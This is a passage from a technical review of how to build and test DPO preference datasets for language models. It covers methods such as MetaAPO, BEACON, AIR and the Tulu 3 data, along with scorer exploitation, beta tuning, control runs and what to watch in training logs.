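The two experiments replayed different kinds of old pairs. In the first, many of the responses came from the student one or two rounds earlier, and the replayed share was small. In the second, other models had written every response, and the student had already trained on all the pairs once. Replaying a small share of recent on-policy pairs therefore looks reasonable, but repeating the whole original dataset doesn't. The raw win rate changed by 3.5 points in the first experiment and 0.1 points in the second, far less than the length-controlled win rate, so a large part of the effect was on length.

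### Refreshing only some prompts

Yang and colleagues' method, MetaAPO, makes new pairs where the student's preferences differ most from those in the old pairs. It starts with ordinary DPO on the existing pairs, because every margin is zero before training. Then, in each of three rounds, it computes $\log\sigma(m)$ for every old pair, where $m$ is the DPO margin. A small neural network turns this number into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1.

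With probability $1-w$, where $w$ is the prompt's weight, the student writes eight new responses to the prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst as a new pair. The loss then weights the old pair by $w$ and the new pair by $1-w$. For example, a prompt with a weight of 0.3 has a 70 percent chance of getting a new pair, which then receives 70 percent of the weight in the loss.

The two students were an 8B Llama model and a 7B Qwen model, both after SFT only.

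| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, IFEval | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.3 | 71.0 | 34.1 | |
| DPO on existing pairs | 25.2 | 70.2 | 36.8 | |
| New pairs for every prompt | 40.0 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 395 |
| MetaAPO | 43.2 | 68.2 | 47.7 | 186 |

The reward model learned from the same UltraFeedback labels as the DPO baseline, so the large gap between the second and third rows comes from fresh responses rather than extra preference data. The gap doesn't show whether repeated rounds help, because no baseline used a single batch of the student's own pairs.

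MetaAPO scored new responses for 58 percent as many prompts as the version that refreshed everything. A simple cut-off can choose the prompts nearly as well as the neural network. A run that refreshed every prompt whose old pair fell below a fixed score, but kept the network's weights in the loss, reached 42.9 on AlpacaEval for the Llama student. It used slightly fewer new pairs than MetaAPO but trailed it by about three points on Arena-Hard. Refreshing a random half of the prompts reached 38.5. The network's weights in the loss matter more than its choice of prompts. Counting old and new pairs equally cut the AlpacaEval score to 37.7. Using a fixed formula instead of the network, both to choose prompts and to weight the loss, cut it to 40.5, about the same as refreshing every prompt with ordinary DPO. Sampling time fell by 69 percent, which is harder to explain because the number of prompts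 sampled fell by only 42 percent.

The network's training rule also shifts weight towards whichever pair has the higher $\log\sigma(m)$, which is the pair the student already orders more confidently. Yang and colleagues interpret a high value for the new pair as potential gain, but it could also mean the pair is easy.

### How many samples per prompt

Tsai and colleagues tried one, three, five and seven samples per prompt and got results of 44.9, 46.0, 43.9 and 44.2, which show no trend. One sample was enough to make a pair only because GPT-4o supplied another candidate. The number of pairs grew from 6,733 with one sample to 68,819 with seven, which is another sign that the number of pairs mattered little.

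*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of responses by prompt. The student first writes three responses, a reward model scores them, and the method estimates the mean and spread of scores for that prompt. It keeps sampling while the expected improvement in the best score is greater than a fixed penalty per sample.

If scores are normally distributed and the best so far is one standard deviation above the mean, one more sample raises the best score by 0.083 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of 2, the expected gain is 0.17, which exceeds a sampling penalty of 0.1, so sampling continues. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected gain is only 0.04, so sampling stops. The actual rule also accounts for uncertainty about the mean and spread, and for the option to continue after the next sample, so it sometimes keeps sampling when this calculation would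 stop.

Wan and colleagues tested the method in seven rounds of DPO on 7,500 maths problems, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. One run always took 16 samples per prompt, and the adaptive run took between 3 and 16. Accuracy was comparable throughout, and the adaptive run needed fewer samples over the rounds because the student's answers became more consistent. They plot this decline but do not state the total reduction. Their headline reduction of up to 80 percent comes from a different use, picking the best answer to a user's question from at most 32 samples.

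Sampling one response at a time is slow on hardware built for batches. In tests, batches of eight made the method 2.85 times as fast but raised the average number of samples from 15.8 to 19.4. The rule also checks only for a good chosen response. It stops early on prompts where all the scores are close, which are the most likely to yield a pair with an unreliable label, so a minimum score gap is still necessary.

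### How the loop goes wrong

**Exploitation of the scorer.** Each round samples from a student that has just learned what the scorer rewards, so the scorer's mistakes become more common in the next set of pairs. When this happens, the training scorer's scores rise while results on independent tests stay flat or fall. In Yang and colleagues' table, refreshing every prompt raised AlpacaEval by 22.7 points but lowered IFEval by 7.6, probably because a general reward model gives little weight to following exact instructions. The collapsed runs in Oh and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, are the extreme case.

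The Mistral student's average answer grew from 1,375 characters to 2,424, then 5,365, then 7,506 over three rounds. The Llama student's grew from 2,237 to 3,786, and about 5 percent of its answers reached or nearly reached the token limit. Its median was only 2,796, so a few very long answers pulled up the average. Both the average and the median are worth tracking after every round.

Samples for the same prompt lose variety as they begin to share their wording and approach. The risk is highest when the student scores its own responses, for the reason given in the section on labelling. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the extreme case, in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current student. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) trains a model to design protein sequences, and samples at a higher temperature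 in training than in evaluation to keep the candidates varied.

As the student improves, its worst responses get better faster than its best ones, so the chosen and rejected responses become more similar. In Tsai and colleagues' Llama runs, the average rating of rejected responses rose from 1.68 to 2.67 on a scale from 0 to 6, while that of chosen responses stayed near 5.7. The number of Mistral pairs that met the same minimum margin fell from 63,978 in round 1 to 27,261 in round 3.

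A narrower spread also makes labels less reliable. In the earlier five-sample example, the chance of mislabeling a pair with the average best-worst gap rises to 5 percent if the spread of true quality halves, and to 21 percent if it halves again. Ties are another sign of a narrower spread. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), rounds scored by a reward model had 4,000 pairs each, but rounds in which the student judged its own responses had 2,957 to 3,696 because many responses got the same score.

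*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) keeps chosen and rejected responses distinct by taking rejected ones from the initial model and chosen ones from a more advanced version of the student, trained for that purpose. It reports better results from two rounds than standard self-rewarding achieved in four, although each round trains an extra model. Using the initial model's responses makes the preference labels clearer, but the rejected responses are somewhat less relevant to the student's current mistakes.

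### When one batch is enough

For a student that has already had full post-training, one batch of its own pairs, made before DPO begins, is usually enough when the scorer is only moderately reliable or few unused prompts remain. In Tsai and colleagues' experiments, students whose rater came from their own model family got at least two thirds of their total gain from the first round. Stopping early also makes sense when the student scores its own responses, because nothing outside the loop corrects its errors.

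More rounds are easier to justify when the student has just finished SFT, a verifier or strong independent judge is available, and each round uses new prompts. If generation takes most of the compute, a sensible first way to reduce it is to make new pairs only for prompts with low margins.

Before starting a second round, the builder can recompute the consistency weight of the old rejected responses with the trained student. If the weight has hardly changed, the pairs aren't stale. If it has fallen sharply, the builder can generate a few hundred new samples and check whether enough pairs still pass the minimum gap to make the round worthwhile.

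## Complete recipes and how to test one

A builder has to make these choices together, and a rule that helps on its own may add little when combined with others. *AIR* is the most useful test of this because it varied the labelling, the response pairs and the prompts while keeping the same student model and loss.

### AIR: how to score

The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt, it wrote four responses at a high temperature, and models from a pool of 16 others wrote four more. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored the responses from 0 to 9. Most runs used 30,000 pairs, a beta of 0.1 and one pass over the data. Each result is the average score on MT-Bench (times ten), Arena-Hard, WildBench (difficult questions from real users), LiveBench (questions with known answers) and the Eurus suite (code, maths and reasoning). The student averaged 34.03 before DPO.

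The simplest labelling method, in which the judge scored one response at a time with no guidelines, gave the student its highest score, 43.45. Showing the judge two responses at once gave 41.47. Adding general guidelines or asking for explanations gave scores between 41.2 and 41.8, and a checklist written for each prompt lowered the score to 40.33. Scoring one response at a time also did best with a Qwen judge (43.42 against 41.90 for the next best) and with UltraFeedback prompts (42.66 against 41.93). About half of its lead over plain two-at-a-time scoring in the main test comes from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions.

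A reward model that topped RewardBench, a test of how often a scorer picks the better of two responses, scored 94.3 against the Llama judge's 84.0. But the student trained on pairs the reward model labelled was 1.4 points weaker than the one trained on the judge's pairs.

Averaging five scores per response gave a result 1.9 points lower than using a single score, and weighting scores by their probabilities gave a result 1.4 points lower. *AIR* attributes the difference to the consistency of a single deterministic score. Ties may also contribute, because whole-number scores tie often and averaged scores rarely do. Tied responses can't form a pair, so using a single whole-number score may in effect set a minimum gap between paired responses.

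### AIR: which pairs and prompts

Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points did better than pairs with a gap of 1 by 1.29 points on average, and better than pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.42. The drop for wide gaps is much larger than in the experiments described earlier, possibly because of one model in the pool, Phi-3-mini. It averaged 3.59 while the others averaged between 5.45 and 7.13, so it probably wrote many of the rejected responses in the widest pairs. The student could then have learned to avoid that model's habits.

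The absolute quality of the chosen response mattered more than the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. With the distribution of gaps held constant, training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding about chosen responses.

To select prompts, *AIR* scored five responses from different models to each prompt and computed the variance of the scores. Prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 gave the best results, 2.2 points above prompts that two LLM judges had both rated excellent. Part of this effect overlaps with the rule about gaps, because the variance limit also excludes wide gaps. If the highest and lowest of five scores differ by $R$, the variance is at least $R^2/10$, which occurs when the other three scores lie halfway between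 them. A gap of 4 therefore gives a variance of at least 1.6, so the limit removes every prompt whose five scores span 4 or more. Multi-turn prompts added 0.7 points on the second turn of MT-Bench and nothing elsewhere.

### AIR: mixing the student's responses with outside ones

The best mixture paired one student response with each of four outside responses and labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as chosen. It beat pairs made only of outside responses by 1.38 points and pairs made only of student responses by 2.56 points. All the mixtures used four pairs per prompt and the same distribution of score gaps.

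Two further datasets kept the half-and-half mixture but fixed which side the student's response was on.

| Pairs | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 |
| Score decides | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 |
| Student's response always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Outside response always chosen | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 |

When the outside response was always chosen, the student gained almost nothing on the two chat benchmarks and lost five points on LiveBench. *AIR* calls this a collapse and attributes it to constantly training the student against its own text. Poor labels can't be the cause, because the chosen responses scored high and the rejected ones scored low. Always choosing the student's own response avoided the collapse on chat but also lowered the LiveBench score, which fits the earlier warnings about letting authorship predict the label.

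### AIR: the combined gain

The last experiment added the rules one at a time, with 14,000 pairs at every step.

| Rule added | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 34.03 | |
| Ordinary pairs, scored two at a time | 40.37 | 6.34 |
| Score one response at a time | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Gap of 2 or 3 | 42.60 | 0.45 |
| High-scoring chosen response | 43.96 | 1.36 |
| Student's response against outside ones | 44.61 | 0.65 |
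| Low-variance prompts | 45.68 | 1.07 |

The five rules together added 5.31 points, a little less than ordinary DPO had already added. About 85 percent of that came from the three benchmarks that an LLM grades. The LiveBench score rose by 2.3 points and the Eurus score by 1.6.

The gain from each step depends on the order in which the steps were added. The gap rule might have added more if it had come first, and the variance filter might have added more without a gap rule in place. The table gives one score per step with no spread across seeds, so the 0.45 and 0.65 gains could be noise.

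### The Tülu 3 preference data

*Tulu 3* (2024), Allen AI's report on its open model, describes the dataset that several earlier experiments used as the expensive baseline. Its prompts came from the SFT data, unused prompts from the same sources, UltraFeedback, and instructions with added constraints such as a required format. Four models drawn at random from a pool answered each prompt. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random response with a lower average became the rejected one.

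The final set for the 8B model has 271,409 pairs. In 19,444 of them, about 7 percent, one response comes from the student. Another 19,890 pairs use hard negatives. To make these, GPT-4o loosened one constraint in a prompt, and the answer to the rewritten prompt became the rejected response to the original. These pairs clearly raised IFEval scores, while similar sets aimed at maths and code didn't improve scores on their own benchmarks.

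The researchers also tested the main design choices separately:

- **Size.** More distinct prompts improved several benchmarks. Making 383,000 pairs from UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts gave about the same average as one pair per prompt, with slight drops on GSM8K and AlpacaEval.
- **New prompts.** Prompts that the student hadn't seen in SFT did slightly better than reused ones, and the best mixture contained both.
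- **On-policy share.** Adding student responses beat using only outside ones.
- **Judge.** Five judges labelled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the students' averages ranged only from 56.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) to 57.3 (GPT-4o).
- **Verification.** Of about 66,000 pairs with added constraints, only 26,000 had a chosen response that passed an automatic check of the constraint. Using only those added one point on IFEval and slightly lowered the average, so the team kept the unchecked pairs.

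Training settings affected the results far more than the choice of judge. With UltraFeedback pairs and an SFT model that scored 55.7, the average ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on the beta, learning rate and number of passes. The team's loss divides each response's log-probability by its length and uses a beta of 5. For a 200-token response, that is equivalent to a beta of 0.025 in the ordinary loss, so beta values from different recipes can't be compared without knowing which loss each recipe used.

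The final mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B model. The team suggests the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than it.

### Two recipes from 2026

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) documents two Japanese models built entirely from resources that other developers can use and reproduce. This requirement ruled out GPT-4o, Claude and Llama as labellers, so the team used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The SFT model wrote four responses per prompt at a temperature of 1.0. The pipeline paired the best response with the worst and applied the filters mentioned earlier: a length ratio of at most 1.5 for every pair and, for ordinary prompts, a top score above 6 out of 10 and a gap of at least 2. For safety prompts, scored from 1 to 5, the top score had to be above 3 and the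 gap at least 1. If several responses tied for the lowest score, up to two of them became rejected responses.

Each model got its own dataset, with 154,561 pairs for the 8B model and 144,131 for the larger one. Beta was 0.5, without length normalisation. Filtering left one maths source with 5,000 pairs at each of the low and medium settings for reasoning length, but only 874 at the high setting, so the final data from that source leans towards shorter reasoning. The evaluation compares the finished models with older models and models from elsewhere, not with their SFT versions, so it doesn't show what DPO added.

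Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, do report that comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions through many rounds of web search, first with SFT and then with DPO. The SFT model made several attempts at each task, and an LLM scored each attempt for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, and kept a pair only if the chosen attempt scored higher than the rejected one.

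DPO on about 21,000 such pairs raised scores on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The largest gain was on GAIA (questions for general-purpose assistants), from 47.6 to 51.5, but the reported percentages fit a test of 103 questions, so this is only four more correct answers. The consistent improvement across six benchmarks and three model sizes is better evidence than any single score.

The gains in the table have different baselines and can't be ranked against each other.

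| | Responses from | Labeller | Pairing rule | Filter | Pairs | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AIR* | Student and 16 other models | Llama 3.1 70B | Student against outside, higher score chosen | Gap 2–3, chosen at least 8, low-variance prompts | 14,000 | 5.3 over ordinary pairs |
| *Tulu 3* | Model pool, student in 7% of pairs | GPT-4o | Best over a random lower one | Lower average required | 271,409 | 1.8 over UltraFeedback |
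| Liu and colleagues | Student | gpt-oss-120b | Best over worst | Top score, gap, length ratio | 154,561 | No SFT comparison |
| Zhou and colleagues | Student | LLM | Two best over two worst | Strictly higher score | 21,000 | 1.0–3.9 over SFT |

Even a plausible labelling rule needs checking. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) first labelled one group of responses positive and another negative by construction, without measuring their quality, but a judge's scores then favoured the negative group. The final pairs use a composite of the judge's scores, the language of the reasoning and the lengths. From 60,850 prompts with four responses each, the 8B model got 12,204 pairs, about one for every five prompts.

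### Matching beta to the gap

The best beta depends on the pairs, but builders often tune it once and keep it when the pairs change. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) showed the effect of the pairs with two datasets. The low-gap one was Anthropic's dialogues, and the high-gap one replaced their rejected responses with responses from a small SFT model. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4B student's win rate from 42 to 33 percent on the low-gap data, but a higher beta helped on the high-gap data.

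This is because, under the DPO loss, a larger beta makes an easy pair lose its influence sooner, before the student has moved far from the reference model.

Their method adjusts beta for every batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \left[1+\alpha\,(\bar M - M_0)\right]\beta_0$$

$\bar M$ is the batch's average DPO margin, calculated with the base value $\beta_0$, and $M_0$ is a running average of that margin over earlier batches. $\alpha$ controls how strongly beta is adjusted. With $\beta_0=0.1$, $\alpha=0.5$, a running average of 1 and a batch average of 1.6, beta becomes 0.13. The method also drops a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs whose margins are far from the average.

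The two changes together raised a 2.8B student's win rate from 51.5 to 57.1 percent and Llama 3 8B's AlpacaEval score from 40.4 to 43.4. Setting beta separately for each pair was unstable. When 40 percent of the pairs were high-gap, ordinary DPO scored 29.2, the batch method 34.9 and the per-pair method 16.8.

The high-gap dataset also differed in who wrote the rejected responses, so the larger beta may have helped by limiting how much the student learned the author's habits. Either way, a builder who changes the pairing rule should repeat the beta search. *AIR* used a beta of 0.1 for both narrow and wide gaps, which may explain some of the penalty it reported for wide ones.

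### From 10,000 prompts to a dataset

This worked example combines rules from the recipes for a general assistant. **The counts are invented.** The student writes four responses per prompt, two outside models write one each, and a judge scores all six responses from 1 to 10.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Collect prompts | | 10,000 prompts |
| Drop duplicates and overlaps with benchmarks | 500 | 9,500 prompts |
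| Generate six responses per prompt | | 57,000 responses |
| Drop empty, broken or cut-off responses | 1,710 | 55,290 responses |
| Score each response once | | 55,290 scores |
| Require a top score of at least 7 | 1,400 | 8,100 prompts |
| Pair best with worst, require a gap of at least 2 | 2,700 | 5,400 pairs |
| Require a length ratio of at most 1.5 | 700 | 4,700 pairs |
| Ask a second judge in both orders, drop disagreements | 700 | 4,000 pairs |
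| Balance the authors | 500 | 3,500 pairs |
| Hold out a tenth for validation | 350 | 3,150 pairs |

The second judge makes 9,400 comparisons, two for each of the 4,700 pairs that reach it. The judge runs after the length filter because the filter needs no model calls.

Suppose that 1,800 of the 4,000 pairs compare two student responses and 300 compare two outside responses. In the other 1,900 pairs, which are mixed, the outside response won 1,200 times and the student's response won 700 times. The author balance drops 500 of those 1,200 pairs, leaving 700 wins for each side, so authorship no longer predicts the label in the mixed pairs.

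The final set has fewer than one pair for every three prompts, and each training pair took about 18 responses and 20 judge calls. At this yield, 10,000 training pairs would need about 32,000 prompts.

The gap filter removes the most prompts, but lowering its threshold would bring back the least reliable labels. A better way to keep more prompts is to form a new pair when one fails the length test, matching the best response with the next-lowest-scoring one that passes both the gap and length tests.

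This is the stage to run the classifier check for surface features on the 3,150 pairs, then count the pairs per task and compare the counts with the original 10,000 prompts.

### Control runs

An improvement over the SFT model can have causes other than well-made pairs. Five control runs, each with the same number of training steps as the main run, separate the possible causes.

| Control | What it changes | Result that counts against the recipe |
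|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen responses | Removes the rejected responses | It matches DPO, so the contrast added nothing |
| Reversed labels | Swaps chosen and rejected | It also beats the SFT model |
| Random labels | Picks the chosen response by coin toss | It comes close to the real labels |
| Random pairing | Takes any two responses to a prompt and labels them by score | It matches the pairing rule |
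| Equal volume | Uses random unfiltered pairs, as many as the final set has | It matches the filters |

Training on reversed labels is the strictest test of whether the direction of the preference matters. When Geng and colleagues reversed their pairs, the student got worse. If a student improves with both correct and reversed labels, the gain probably comes from something the two runs share, such as a shift towards the style common to both responses in a pair. Random labels should leave a student near its starting point, because the average initial update is zero.

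These controls take little compute at the scale of the example. Allen AI's 8B run took ten hours on eight H100 GPUs for 271,409 pairs, so 3,150 pairs of similar length would take about seven minutes on the same hardware. Running the main recipe and five controls, each with three seeds, would take about two hours, not counting evaluation.

Seeds matter because many of the gains in these recipes are small. Suppose a student's average has a standard deviation of 0.8 points from seed to seed. With $n$ seeds per recipe, the difference between two recipes has a standard error of $0.8\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 1.1 points for one seed, 0.65 for three and 0.5 for five. A gain of half a point would be hard to detect even with five seeds. Changing only the training seed understates the variation, since a new sample of responses would give different pairs, so at least one repeat should generate the pairs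 again.

The main evaluation needs a judge from a different model family than the labeller and at least one benchmark with checkable answers. *AIR* meets both conditions, so readers can see how much smaller the gains were on checkable answers.

Human comparisons also need careful analysis. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* compared an SFT model with the same model after further DPO. The DPO model won more of the direct comparisons, but the difference wasn't significant once the analysis accounted for the correlation between the three judgements of the same responses ($p = 0.166$). If three assessors always agreed, their judgements would carry no more information than one assessor's, and treating them as independent would make the estimated standard error 1.7 times too small. The direct comparison also disagreed with the comparison against the original baseline, where the DPO model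 had a lower win rate than the SFT model.

### What to watch in the training logs

At the first training step, the student and the reference model are identical, so the loss should be 0.693 and every margin should be zero. Any other value suggests that the two models have different weights or input formatting, or that dropout is active.

**Truncation.** Cutting long responses during training can remove the part that made one response in a pair better than the other. Allen AI's limit was 2,048 tokens per sequence. The log should include the number of responses that exceed the limit.

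The student-against-student pairs and the mixed pairs need separate margin curves. If the margin grows much faster on the mixed pairs, the student is probably learning to recognize who wrote the response.

**Training accuracy** is the share of training pairs that the student orders as labelled. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a student that has learned only the true preferences would level off near 90 percent. Accuracy that keeps rising towards 100 percent suggests that the student is memorising the wrong labels.

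**Held-out loss.** A rise while the training loss falls is a sign of overfitting.

The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses need separate curves. A moderate fall in the chosen curve also occurs in good runs, so it is a reason to read the model's outputs rather than to stop training.

The student can answer the same 50 prompts every few hundred steps, or every few dozen in a run as short as the example's. Average and median length, repeated phrases, formatting marks and the share of answers that hit the token limit will often show a problem before a benchmark does.
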